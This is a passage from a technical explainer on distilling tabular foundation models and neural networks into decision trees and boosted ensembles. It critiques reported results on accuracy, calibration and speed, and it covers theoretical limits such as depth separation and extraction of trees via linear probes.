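*Pocket Foundation Models*, from May 2026, reports a much larger test, on 153 classification datasets. Its teachers were tabular foundation models, which read the whole training table each time they make a prediction. Developers train such a network once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables, and it can then make predictions from a new table without changes to its weights.

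As explained earlier, such a teacher largely repeats the true label of any row that is already in its table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops the TabPFN series of these models, describes a final step that shows why. The network compares the new row $m$ with every labelled row $n$ and takes a weighted average of the labels:

$$p_m = \sum_n \alpha_{mn}\,y_n$$

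For a two-class problem, $y_n$ is 1 if row $n$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha_{mn}$ add up to 1 and are larger for rows that the network finds similar to the new one. (TabPFN-3 averages several such sums. It was not one of the teachers in the study, but they also read the labels in the table.)

Suppose a bank uses such a network to score applicant C, who did not repay, from the table of eight loans. If C's own row is in the table, no other row resembles the query more, and it might get 99.9% of the weight. The output is at most 0.001. If the bank removes C's row, the weight goes to other applicants, perhaps 40% to B, 30% to D and 30% to E. B and D repaid and E did not, so the output is 0.70. Only this second output contains information about applicants like C, because the first just repeats C's label.

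Tanna and colleagues describe the same effect in a five-class dataset. The teacher's probabilities had an average entropy of 0.6 to 0.9 for rows outside the table, with two or three classes getting a noticeable share, compared with about 0.001 for rows inside it.

Tanna and colleagues' remedy is out-of-fold labelling, which uses the kind of five-part cross-validation that *Rectified Decision Trees* used in 2019. They divide the data into five parts, or "folds", then train the teacher on four at a time and use it to label the fifth, so it is never trained on the true label of a row it labels. They keep the mix of classes about the same in each fold. They also set a separate temperature for each row, between 1 and 5, which is higher when the teacher is less certain.

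The idea also appears in stacking, an established way of combining models in which a second model learns from the out-of-fold predictions of the first. Labelling this way takes a lot of computation with an ordinary network, because the analyst has to train another network for each part of the data. With a tabular foundation model, the analyst only has to change the input table.

Tanna and colleagues call the procedure mandatory and claim that skipping it makes students worse than those trained on true labels, but they report no experiment without it. Their explanation suggests a milder result, because if the soft labels for seen rows are nearly identical to the true labels, a student trained on them should do about as well as one trained on the true labels.

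The problem arises only because the student learns from the rows in the teacher's own table. The teacher can read the whole training table while labeling other rows, such as artificial ones or applications whose outcome the bank never learned. Tanna and colleagues trained their trees only on the training table, which had fewer than about 3,200 rows for half of the datasets. Using more rows labeled by the teacher might have produced closer copies.

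### Results on 153 datasets

The tree students used XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, three popular programs for gradient boosting. The table shows average AUC over the 153 datasets.

| Teacher | Teacher's AUC | XGBoost copy | CatBoost copy | LightGBM copy | Neural copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.842 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.846 |
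| LimiX | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.845 |
| Orion-MSP | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.829 |
| None (true labels only) | | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.872 | |

XGBoost trained on true labels had an AUC of 0.872, the best teacher had 0.908, and the XGBoost copy of that teacher had 0.882. Copying therefore closed about 28% of the gap between XGBoost and the teacher, compared with about 19% for CatBoost and about 17% for LightGBM.

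Tanna and colleagues emphasise a more impressive figure of 96.5%, which is the XGBoost copy's AUC divided by that of the best teacher on each dataset. But XGBoost trained on true labels, without a teacher, reaches 96% of TabICLv2's average AUC, and random guessing reaches 55% because its AUC is 0.5.

Every tree copy scored 0.018 to 0.030 below its teacher, so copying is worthwhile only if the teacher is ahead of ordinary boosted trees by about that much. Orion-MSP was ahead by at most 0.006, and its tree copies were clearly worse than trees trained on true labels.

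Tanna and colleagues say that a better teacher always produced a better student in all four families. Their figures support this for the trees, but among the neural students, the copy of the best teacher came third out of four. They also averaged the soft labels of several teachers, but the best combination raised the XGBoost copy's AUC by only 0.0006.

#### The comparison with CatBoost

*Pocket Foundation Models* claims in its abstract a statistically significant advantage over a "tuned CatBoost baseline", with a p-value of 0.0008. The XGBoost copy of TabICLv2 beat CatBoost on only 51% of the datasets. Its average lead was 0.006 because its wins were larger than its losses, averaging 0.021 compared with 0.010.

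Tanna and colleagues did not tune CatBoost for individual datasets. They used the same number and depth of trees for all of them and replaced missing values with zero. Proper tuning could plausibly remove a lead of 0.006.

The p-value also treats the 153 datasets as independent, but at least a dozen appear in the list more than once under different numbers, including the German credit data and the US census data. Each configuration ran once, with one random seed, so the results on individual datasets are rough. All five authors work for Lexsi Labs, which distributes the method in its software library, but they report that their own model, Orion-MSP, was the worst of the four teachers.

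#### Where the gains were

The copy's lead over CatBoost came mostly from datasets with few features. It averaged 0.011 on the 79 datasets with at most 21 features and 0.001 on the other 74. Tanna and colleagues give three examples, all with TabICLv2 as the teacher and XGBoost as the student.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | CatBoost | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of contraception | 9 | 1,104 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.774 |
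| Software defects | 21 | 391 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Internet advertisements | 1,558 | 2,459 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.950 |

On the advertisements dataset, the copy did much worse than CatBoost. It scored 0.022 below its teacher, close to the average loss over all the datasets, but the teacher, unusually, already scored below CatBoost. Tanna and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as distillation amplifying the teacher's weakness. The number of features may matter mainly because it affects the teacher's lead over CatBoost, but the study doesn't report that lead separately for the two groups of datasets.

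On the other two datasets, the copy scored higher than its teacher. Tanna and colleagues suggest that using five different teacher contexts smooths out errors in the labels. That may be so, but the software dataset has only 522 rows, which leaves about 131 for testing, far too few to distinguish 0.768 from 0.763.

#### Speed

TabICLv2 took 151 milliseconds per batch on a data-centre graphics processor. The XGBoost copy took 1.9 milliseconds on a single core of an ordinary processor, which is about 79 times faster. A payment company that has to decide within a few milliseconds whether a transaction is fraudulent might be able to use the copy but not TabICLv2.

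But ordinary boosted trees are also fast enough. CatBoost trained on true labels took 1.2 milliseconds, less than any of the tree copies, so the only reason to use a copy instead of ordinary trees is its accuracy.

#### Why keeping the AUC is not fidelity

Tanna and colleagues treat the ratio of the student's AUC to the teacher's as a measure of how faithfully the student replicates the teacher. The ratio can't measure this, because each AUC is calculated from one model's predictions and the true labels, without comparing the two models.

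Suppose applicants W and X repaid their loans, and Y and Z did not. The network ranks them, from most to least likely to repay, as W, Y, X, Z. The copy ranks them X, Z, W, Y. Each model ranks the repaying applicant higher in three of the four pairs of one repaying and one non-repaying applicant, so both have an AUC of 0.75 and the copy keeps 100% of the network's AUC. But the models agree on the order of only two of the six possible pairs, so a loan officer who used the copy to explain the network's ranking would usually be wrong.

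### Health data and calibrated probabilities

In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 19 medical datasets with 299 to 9,105 rows, this time running every configuration five times. On the 16 datasets with two classes, the LightGBM copies of single teachers had average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.865, compared with 0.853 for LightGBM trained on true labels and 0.864 to 0.875 for the teachers. The copy of TabPFN-2.6 closed about half the gap between LightGBM trained on true labels and its teacher, a larger share than on the 153 datasets.

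But the gap was already small, and logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per feature, reached an AUC of 0.857 when trained on the true labels. A hospital that used one of these copies instead would gain at most 0.008 in AUC.

The copies did improve calibration, meaning that events they gave a 20% probability happened closer to 20% of the time. The usual measure is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Over 12 datasets, this gap was 0.090 for LightGBM trained on true labels, 0.061 for the LightGBM copy of TabPFN-2.6, and 0.053 for TabPFN-2.6 itself.

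Soft labels plausibly improve calibration, since boosting on hard labels tends to produce overconfident probabilities. But copying is not the only way to get better calibration. Rescaling the ordinary LightGBM model's probabilities with a single temperature after training reduced its calibration gap from 0.090 to 0.069, and logistic regression had a gap of 0.062 without any adjustment.

In the same study, a LightGBM copy did much worse than TabPFN-2.5 on a kidney-disease dataset with three classes and 400 rows, with an AUC of 0.749 compared to 0.985. Tanna and colleagues blame their fitting of the trees, which treats each class as a separate regression problem, and recommend regarding their method as experimental for three or more classes. A loss that trains all the classes together, such as the multi-class cross-entropy described earlier, would probably avoid the problem.

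A similar problem may affect *Pocket Foundation Models*, which also fits a separate regression for each class and includes datasets with up to ten classes. It doesn't report results for two-class datasets separately, so its averages could include similar failures. If they do, a better loss might close more than 28% of the gap.

### Soft labels against hard labels

A boosted copy differs from boosted trees trained on true labels in its targets, row weights and loss, among other things. To test whether soft labels themselves help, an experiment has to change only the labels.

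Tanna and colleagues come closest to this in the test of neural students described earlier, where students trained on true labels alone beat those trained with the full loss. The other settings fit the same pattern.

| Setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| True labels only | 0.863 |
| Mixed labels, temperature fixed at 1 | 0.855 |
| Mixed labels, temperature set for each row | 0.829 |
| Soft labels only | 0.814 |
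| Mixed labels, temperature fixed at 5 | 0.810 |

In general, the student did worse as the labels got softer. Only the result for true labels is statistically significant by the study's own test. The health study, which prints the same table, explains that five datasets could give such a low p-value because the test counts each run on each dataset as a separate observation. Runs on the same dataset are not independent, so this is still weak evidence.

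It is also unclear whether the result applies to trees. The neural students were unstable on small datasets and sometimes collapsed to nearly random predictions, which the LightGBM students did not do. Tanna and colleagues left the equivalent test on trees for later work. They mention only that, in some unfinished runs with LightGBM, the special parts of the loss mattered less than the variation between datasets.

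*Rectified Decision Trees* tests the labels on single trees rather than boosted ones. It grows trees on different blends of each row's true label and the teacher's probabilities. The table shows six of its ten datasets, all with a random forest as teacher. The last column gives the average share of the true label in the most accurate blend.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with blended labels | Share of true label |
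|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 1% |
| German credit | 2 | 68.4% | 73.4% | 7% |
| Choice of contraception | 3 | 48.3% | 55.1% | 0% |
| Land cover | 9 | 76.6% | 77.6% | 54% |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 79.8% | 81.4% | 57% |
| Printed letters | 26 | 85.7% | 86.0% | 90% |

With two or three classes, the best blends of soft and true labels were almost entirely soft and raised accuracy by up to seven points. With nine or more classes, the best blends contained mostly true labels and raised accuracy much less, even though soft labels carry more information when there are many classes. *Rectified Decision Trees* suggests that with more classes, the teacher's probabilities also contain more errors, and those errors do more harm.

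The gains were small when the teachers were neural networks. On the MNIST digits, a tree grown on the raw pixels with true labels was 87.6% accurate. Trees trained to copy three networks, which were 98.3% to 99.5% accurate, reached 88.2% to 88.6%. Copying closed less than a tenth of the gap in accuracy, probably because a single tree that tests one pixel at a time can't represent what the networks do.

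The comparison probably favours the blended labels. The blends included 100% true labels, and the paper mentions no separate data for choosing the best blend. If it was chosen using the test data, it could hardly have scored worse than true labels alone.

The trees trained on true labels were also badly overfitted. On German credit, such a tree was less accurate than always predicting that the applicant was a good risk, which is right 70% of the time. The blended-label trees were smaller (2,286 nodes instead of 7,869 on the census data) because they stop splitting once the blended labels favour the same class for every row in a branch. A borrower with an unusual outcome therefore causes no further splits if the teacher's probability outweighs the true label. Pruning an ordinary tree removes many of the same splits and might have given a similar improvement, but the comparison didn't include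 a pruned tree.

The evidence is mixed for ensembles too. Training on a network's outputs improved Kim and colleagues' small forests on only three of five datasets. Soft labels seem most likely to help when the true labels are noisy and the trees would otherwise overfit them. An analyst who wants to replace the network can easily check this by training the same ensemble on the network's outputs and on the true labels, then comparing the results on held-out true labels.

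### TabPFN's distillation engine

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a commercial version of the same idea. Its "distillation engine" takes a training table and produces either a small neural network or a tree ensemble that imitates TabPFN-2.5 on that table. The copy processes one row at a time without the training data, so a company can run it on the systems it already uses for ordinary trees.

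Prior Labs claims that the tree ensemble keeps most of TabPFN-2.5's accuracy, predicts much faster, and still outperforms conventional tree models. It compared the ensemble with XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, both with default settings and after an hour of tuning, which is a stronger comparison than the one in *Pocket Foundation Models*. But Prior Labs chose the datasets itself, all with fewer than 10,000 rows, and shows the results only in a chart. The report doesn't explain how the engine labels its training rows, whether it generates new ones, or whether the trees are boosted.

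Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim. Tanna and colleagues write in the health study that they could not compare their method with the engine because its code is closed.

TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, kept the distillation engine that came with TabPFN-2.5. Prior Labs says the copies run in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor and keep "most of" the new model's performance, but gives no accuracy figures. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, has no section on distillation. It offers users who need quick answers a smaller network that is up to three times faster than TabPFN-3.

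The networks have also become faster. TabPFN-3 can process the training table once and store the results, and it then takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row when it predicts 100 rows together. That is close to the speed of the tree copies, although it requires a powerful graphics processor. As the speed gap narrows, a copy's main practical advantages are that it runs on cheap hardware and belongs to a familiar class of models, as some regulators require.

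### Boosting compared with forests

None of these results show whether boosting copies a network better than a random forest does. Che and colleagues compared boosted copies only with single trees, and neither of the studies by Tanna and colleagues used a forest as a student. Prior Labs doesn't say what type of ensemble it uses.

Kim and colleagues fit both kinds of ensemble to one network, but their forest was much smaller than the boosted students that beat it, and they measured accuracy against the true labels rather than the network's outputs. A fairer test would give both ensembles the same query points and the same total number of leaves, then compare their $R^2$ against the network's outputs on new points. Until someone runs that test on a range of networks, an analyst would do well to try both.

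## Which networks a tree ensemble can match

A tree ensemble can be a poor copy of a network even with plenty of query points and careful training. A tree's output changes in steps, and some networks compute functions that would take millions of steps to approximate. The number of steps needed depends on what the network has learned and which features the trees receive.

### Approximating a slope with steps

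A test such as "income above 45" draws a boundary at a right angle to the income axis. Each leaf is therefore a box with limits on some of the features, and the tree's output is constant inside it. A network's output usually changes gradually across the box.

Suppose the network's probability of repayment changes by at most 0.01 for every thousand dollars of income. In a leaf that covers 10 thousand dollars, the network's outputs differ by at most 0.10, so a value in the middle of their range is never off by more than 0.05. With several features, the changes add up. If the output changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of feature $i$, and the leaf has width $w_i$ in that feature, then the best constant for the leaf satisfies

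$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} L_i\,w_i$$

A real leaf holds the mean of the recorded outputs. If that mean lies near one end of their range, the error can be up to twice as large.

A tree with narrow enough leaves can therefore copy any network with limited slopes as closely as an analyst likes, but it may need a very large number of leaves. Suppose a network outputs the average of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. To keep the error below 0.05 everywhere, no leaf can have a larger volume than a cube with sides of 0.1, so the tree needs at least $10^d$ leaves. That is 10 leaves for one feature, 100,000 for five, and $10^{20}$ for 20. This may be one reason the boosted copies tested by Tanna and colleagues gained so little on datasets with more than 21 features, although their study can't separate it from other causes.

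In practice, copies usually need far fewer leaves, because real cases fill only a small part of the space and many networks respond mainly to a few features. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies networks that each control one agent in a team, using 50 features such as the distance to the nearest target. Trained on 100,000 recorded decisions, a tree 15 levels deep had about 1,800 leaves and one 20 levels deep had about 4,200, although a tree with 20 levels can have over a million. Three of the 50 features accounted for 39% of the splits.

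Matching a network's decisions takes fewer leaves than matching its probabilities, because the leaves only have to be narrow near the boundary between classes. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, finds a similar difference when a network with one hidden layer copies a tree. The network can exactly reproduce the tree's decisions about whether points lie inside a box by thresholding a smooth score. But the closer the score itself has to come to the tree's output of 0 or 1, the larger the network's weights have to be.

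### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a network takes two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1. The boundary is a diagonal line across the unit square. A single hidden unit with a weight of 1 on each feature can represent it exactly.

A tree has to approximate the line with a staircase. One way is to cut the square into 25 vertical slabs, each 0.04 wide, and split each slab once on $x_2$, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the slab. This misclassifies two small triangles in each slab. Each triangle has two sides of length 0.02 and an area of 0.0002, so the 50 triangles cover 1% of the square. In general, $k$ slabs take $2k$ leaves and misclassify $1/(4k)$ of the square. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves.

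The problem comes from the choice of axes. If the analyst adds a column for $x_1 + x_2$, one split is enough. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* that for some simple data even the best tree would have to be arbitrarily large, but that a small tree can be enough if the axes are rotated. Their method alternates between growing a tree and adjusting a set of weighted sums that the tree uses as features. The table compares such trees with ordinary ones, all trained on true labels, and gives the average number of splits in brackets.

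| Dataset | Ordinary tree | XGBoost | Tree on learned weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 93.5% (13) | 96.8% (270) | 97.2% (1.3) |
| Wine | 90.4% (8.5) | 95.5% (240) | 98.3% (2.0) |
| Sonar echoes | 73.5% (14) | 85.5% (300) | 79.9% (3.9) |
| Pen-written digits | 96.4% (320) | 99.1% (8,500) | 97.6% (240) |

On the tumour and wine datasets, one or two weighted sums replaced hundreds of ordinary splits. These are easy cases, because logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum for two classes, was 97.4% accurate on the tumours and 98.3% on the wines. On the other two datasets, the boosted ensemble was more accurate.

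### What adding trees makes possible

The diagonal boundary becomes much harder for a single tree to approximate as the number of features grows. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the sum of $d$ features is above $d/2$. A tree can cut $d-1$ of the features into $k$ intervals each and then split once on the last feature, which takes $2k^{d-1}$ leaves, or two billion when there are ten features and ten intervals.

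An ensemble can do the same with one-split trees. For each feature, $k-1$ of these trees add up to a staircase with $k$ steps that approximates the feature's value. The ensemble adds up the $d$ staircases and compares the total with $d/2$, so it needs about $d(k-1)$ splits. With ten features and ten steps per feature, this is 90 splits. If the features are independent and evenly spread, this ensemble misclassifies about 3.5% of cases. With only two features, the ensemble needs no fewer splits, since reproducing the 25 slabs takes 49 either way.

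*To Boost or not to Boost* (2021) explains the advantage of an ensemble over a single tree by counting outputs. The sum of two ten-leaf trees can have up to 100 different outputs, while one 20-leaf tree has at most 20. But only 20 leaf values determine those 100 outputs, so the analyst can't choose each output independently. An ensemble saves the most leaves when the network's function is close to a sum of simpler functions.

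Boosting is better suited than a random forest to finding such a sum, because different boosted trees can fit the contributions of different features. A forest trains each tree separately to fit the whole function, and averaging one-split trees grown this way would not produce the staircases.

Some yes-or-no rules also favour ensembles. One is whether two points in a graph are connected by a path of at most two steps. Le and Weber (2026) prove in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that the size of any decision tree computing this rule must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of points.

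For example, a bank might ask whether money could have passed from account A to account B, either directly or through one of 30 other accounts. The features record which pairs of accounts are linked. A single tree can output "no" only after checking that each of the 30 indirect routes has a missing link. The missing link can be on A's side or on B's side, and every combination needs its own leaf, so the tree needs at least $2^{30}$ leaves, more than a billion. An ensemble can use one small tree per route, which outputs 1 if the route exists and 0 otherwise, and output "yes" if the total is at least 1. This takes 31 trees with 61 splits in total.

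### Functions that need many layers

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proves that some small networks compute functions that no tree ensemble of a practical size can match.

A tree ensemble adds the outputs of its trees, whereas a deep network applies each layer to the output of the one before. Two hidden units can turn an input between 0 and 1 into an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If the next layer does the same to that output, the result has two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers, with 40 hidden units in total, produce 524,288 peaks, and the output crosses one half over a million times. A tree ensemble's output can change only at its thresholds, so it needs over a million splits to follow all the crossings.

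Telgarsky's theorem covers any number of features. For every whole number $k$, there is a network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no sum of trees with at most $2^{k^3}$ nodes in total can match. The two outputs differ by at least 1/64 on average. For $k=3$, the network has 62 layers and 93 units, and no ensemble with up to 134 million nodes can match it. The limit holds even if the trees split on weighted sums of all the features.

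The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. A network trained on a few thousand loans is unlikely to switch between approval and refusal a million times as income rises. The result probably matters more for networks that process images or language, where later layers build on patterns found by earlier ones.

Shallow networks have a similar limit. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes functions that a network with two hidden layers can compute at moderate width, while a network with one hidden layer would need width that grows exponentially with the number of features. Trees can also gain from depth if they are stacked, with each layer using the previous layer's outputs. According to *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024), stacked trees can be exponentially smaller than a single decision tree,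 and at worst they are larger by a factor proportional to the number of features. But a stack would lose much of the readability that makes a tree attractive as a surrogate.

### Outside the range of the data

A boosted copy's output stops changing outside the range of the data, as a forest's does. If the highest income threshold in the ensemble is 120, then raising an applicant's income from 121 to 500 doesn't change any tree's output, so the sum doesn't change either.

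Far enough from the data, no more units switch on or off in a network made of the hidden units described at the start. Its raw score then follows a straight line, which usually slopes. In the earlier example of flats, the gap between the two prices therefore keeps growing as the flat gets larger.

The copy's error is limited when the output is a probability, because a probability can't go above 1. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.80 at an income of $120,000, and its raw score rises by 0.1 for every additional $1,000. At $160,000, the network's probability is 0.995, while the copy's is still about 0.80. The two models make the same decision, but the copy greatly understates the network's certainty.

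Besides querying the network at higher incomes, an analyst can start boosting from a linear regression fitted to the network's outputs, instead of from their mean, and let the trees fit the residuals. Outside the range of the data, the copy then follows the regression's slope, which may differ from the network's.

### Pixels, tokens and named features

Trees work on tables because a column such as "income" means the same thing in every row. As the soybean photographs illustrated, this isn't true of a column of raw pixels.

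Suppose a network detects a small pattern of nine bright pixels anywhere in a 28-by-28-pixel image by sliding one filter with nine weights across it. A single tree has the same difficulty here as with the routes between accounts, because it can output "no" only after finding a dark pixel in every place where the pattern might be. The image has room for 81 such places that don't overlap, with nine pixels in each, so the tree needs at least $9^{81}$ leaves, a number with 78 digits.

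An ensemble could use a separate tree for each of the 676 possible positions. But it would have to learn each position separately, from images in which the pattern appears there, while the network uses every example to improve the same filter. The program that grows the trees would also have trouble choosing the first splits, because a single pixel is very weak evidence of whether the pattern is present. Real image networks combine many such filters over several layers.

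Text causes similar problems. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each column holds the token at one position, then "not" is in the fourth column in "The loan was not repaid" and in the seventh in "In the end the loan was not repaid". The program also must represent tokens as numbers, and a test such as "token number above 4,512" groups unrelated words.

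Giving each word its own column solves both problems but discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" become the same row. This can be good enough for a task such as sorting film reviews, where much of the answer can be predicted from individual words.

Named features avoid much of the difficulty by doing part of the network's work in advance. A program that measures sentence length or counts grammatical errors has already dealt with where things appear in the text, so the forest doesn't have to. This is how the essay-scoring forests reproduced most of the variation in a language model's scores from 61 features. However, the information in the features limits how closely a forest can match the network, and someone has to design them.

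### Trees with learned filters

Instead of designing features by hand, an analyst can let a soft tree learn its own. When Frosst and Hinton applied soft trees to images, the weights in each test formed a filter, with one weight for every pixel. The probability of going right at test $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w_i \cdot x + b_i)}}$$

where $w_i$ is the filter, $b_i$ is a constant, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. One such test can draw the diagonal boundary from the two-feature example. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class.

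Frosst and Hinton fixed the tree's size in advance and used gradient descent to adjust all the filters and leaves together. Early in training, some tests tended to send almost every image the same way, and then they stopped learning. To prevent this, they added a penalty that pushes each test to send half of its images each way. They halved the penalty at each level down, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom of the tree.

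The tree made each prediction using only the leaf that the image was most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining each prediction would then have involved every filter in the tree.

The table shows how much using a network improved these trees. The MNIST figures are those given at the start. The other two tasks are predicting the winner of a Connect Four game from the board and recognising printed letters from simple measurements.

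| Task | Soft tree on true labels | Soft tree with network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On the letters, where the teacher was a group of networks, the copy closed only about a sixth of the gap. The tree for the letters had nine levels, and the other two trees had eight.

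Some of the filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller digit tree, one test near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where it would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

A path through an eight-level soft tree for MNIST digits involves eight filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers. People can view the filters as pictures, which is much easier than reading the numbers, but this wouldn't work for features without a spatial layout. The filters are also fixed in place, so the tree benefits from the digits already being centred.

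### Looking for a tree inside the network

The methods so far train a tree on the network's outputs. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks when an algorithm that also reads the network's weights can efficiently extract a tree.

The theory begins with a definition. Let $f$ be the network, $D$ the distribution that the inputs come from, and $S$ a sample of $n$ inputs. An algorithm $A$ takes $S$ and $f$ and returns a simpler model. The algorithm successfully distils a class of networks if, for every network in the class and every distribution,

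$$\Pr_{S}\left[\,\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[A(S,f)(x)\neq f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon\,\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is the rate at which the copy and the network disagree. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the algorithm must produce a copy with at least 95% agreement in at least 99% of samples. The definition follows a standard one for learning from examples, in which the algorithm sees only the labels.

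If a network with yes-or-no inputs uses only $k$ of its $d$ features, an algorithm can find those features and the exact rule from the network's outputs alone by choosing its queries well. The number of queries grows with $k \log d$ and $2^k$, so a network with thousands of features is manageable if it uses only five of them.

Finding a small tree from outputs alone is much harder in general. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by making an assumption about the network's hidden units.

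#### The linear readability assumption

Suppose a network behaves exactly like the small loan tree, with "income above 45" and "debt above 15" as its yes-or-no features. Each path from the top of the tree corresponds to a statement, such as "income above 45" or "income above 45 and debt not above 15". The assumption is that every such statement can be read from the hidden units with a weighted sum. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of all the hidden units' values for applicant $x$, then for each statement $g$ there is a set of weights $w_g$ such that

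$$w_g\cdot\varphi(x)=g(x)\ \text{ for all } x,\qquad \lVert w_g\rVert\le\tau$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The limit $\tau$ on the size of the weights rules out sums that work only by magnifying tiny differences between hidden units.

Under this assumption, the algorithm can search for the tree one level at a time:

1. List every statement with a single test. For each one, fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the hidden units trained to reproduce the statement.
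2. Discard the statements that the probes reproduce badly. Extend each of the others with one more test, and fit new probes.
3. Repeat until the statements are as long as the tree is deep.
4. For each statement found, estimate how often the network answers "yes" when it is true.
5. Join the statements into the tree that agrees with the network most often, by working out the best subtree for each path and each size.

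The search stays manageable because hidden units can't represent too many unrelated statements with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves a limit on how many they can represent that doesn't depend on the number of features.

The main theorem applies to networks that compute a tree of size $s$ and depth $r$ and satisfy the assumption. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of features, the number of hidden units, $s$, $\tau$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^r$. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor $2^r$ disappears. By comparison, the fastest known method for learning a tree from labelled examples takes time that grows as $d$ raised to a power that increases with $\log s$.

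#### Testing the assumption

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. A network learned each tree from at least 100,000 labelled examples, and the algorithm then tried to recover the tree from the network. The algorithm kept the best few statements at each level instead of using a fixed cut-off for the probes. The table shows the results for the deepest trees, which had five levels.

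| Statements kept at each level | Accuracy of the five recovered trees | Share of possible statements probed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 87–97% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

The algorithm recovered nearly everything while checking a tiny fraction of what an exhaustive search would, which is good evidence that these networks satisfy the assumption closely enough. But they were trained on data labelled by a small tree. A network trained on real loans probably doesn't compute any small tree exactly, and Boix-Adserà accepts that many networks can't be distilled into one. The theorem also covers only single trees, not ensembles.

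Le and Weber tested a version of the assumption on rules that update the nodes of a graph over several rounds, using a small tree for each update. They knew the true trees, so they could fit a probe for every relevant statement. The probes' mean squared error on new inputs was 0.21 for two-level trees and 0.33 for three-level trees. Always outputting one half would give an error of 0.25 on a yes-or-no target, so the probes worked badly, even though the neural networks had learned the rules perfectly.

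The errors were lower for trees with four and five levels, at 0.10 and 0.06. These low errors are also weak support, because long statements may rarely be true, in which case a probe that always outputs 0 would have a low error too. The networks were only 89% and 78% accurate on these deeper rules.

When Le and Weber limited the size of the weights, as the theory requires, the errors rose to between 0.22 and 1.94. Setting all the weights to zero would satisfy the limit and give an error of at most 1, so errors above 1 suggest that the probes were poorly trained, and these errors don't settle whether the assumption holds. The full extraction method, which here produced a model that applies small trees repeatedly, reached accuracies between 63% and 91%.

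An analyst with a real network doesn't know the true tree and has no list of statements to probe. If the algorithm returns a tree that agrees with the network on new inputs, the analyst can use it without checking the assumption. If the tree agrees poorly, the cause is unclear. The network may not compute a small tree, its hidden units may encode the tree in a way that weighted sums can't recover, or the search may have discarded a statement too early.

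### Training the network to suit a tree

Someone who hasn't trained the network yet has another option, which is to make it easier to copy. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed tree regularization, a penalty that discourages a network from making decisions that only a long tree could reproduce. Training minimises

$$\sum_{n}\text{loss}(y_n,\hat{y}_n)+\lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

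where $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's output for case $n$, $W$ stands for all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find $\Omega(W)$, the program fits a decision tree to the network's current yes-or-no decisions and counts the tests that an average case passes through. For the four-leaf loan tree, this number is 2.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the accuracy setting for these trees stays fixed during training. Otherwise, a very crude tree would give a low penalty even for a complicated network.

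Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and growing a tree doesn't provide this. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and use its gradient instead. They train it on sets of weights, some from recent steps and some random, each paired with the path length of the tree fitted to the network with those weights. On speech data, the whole procedure took less than twice as long as training with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights.

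In tests on artificial data with networks that read sequences, the regularized network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with a path length of 10, while networks with ordinary penalties needed a path length of over 25. When predicting outcomes for patients with sepsis, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than theirs at path lengths between 2 and 10. It also usually beat decision trees trained directly on the true labels at the same path length. The trees fitted to the sequence networks agreed with them on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task.

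#### Separate trees for separate regions

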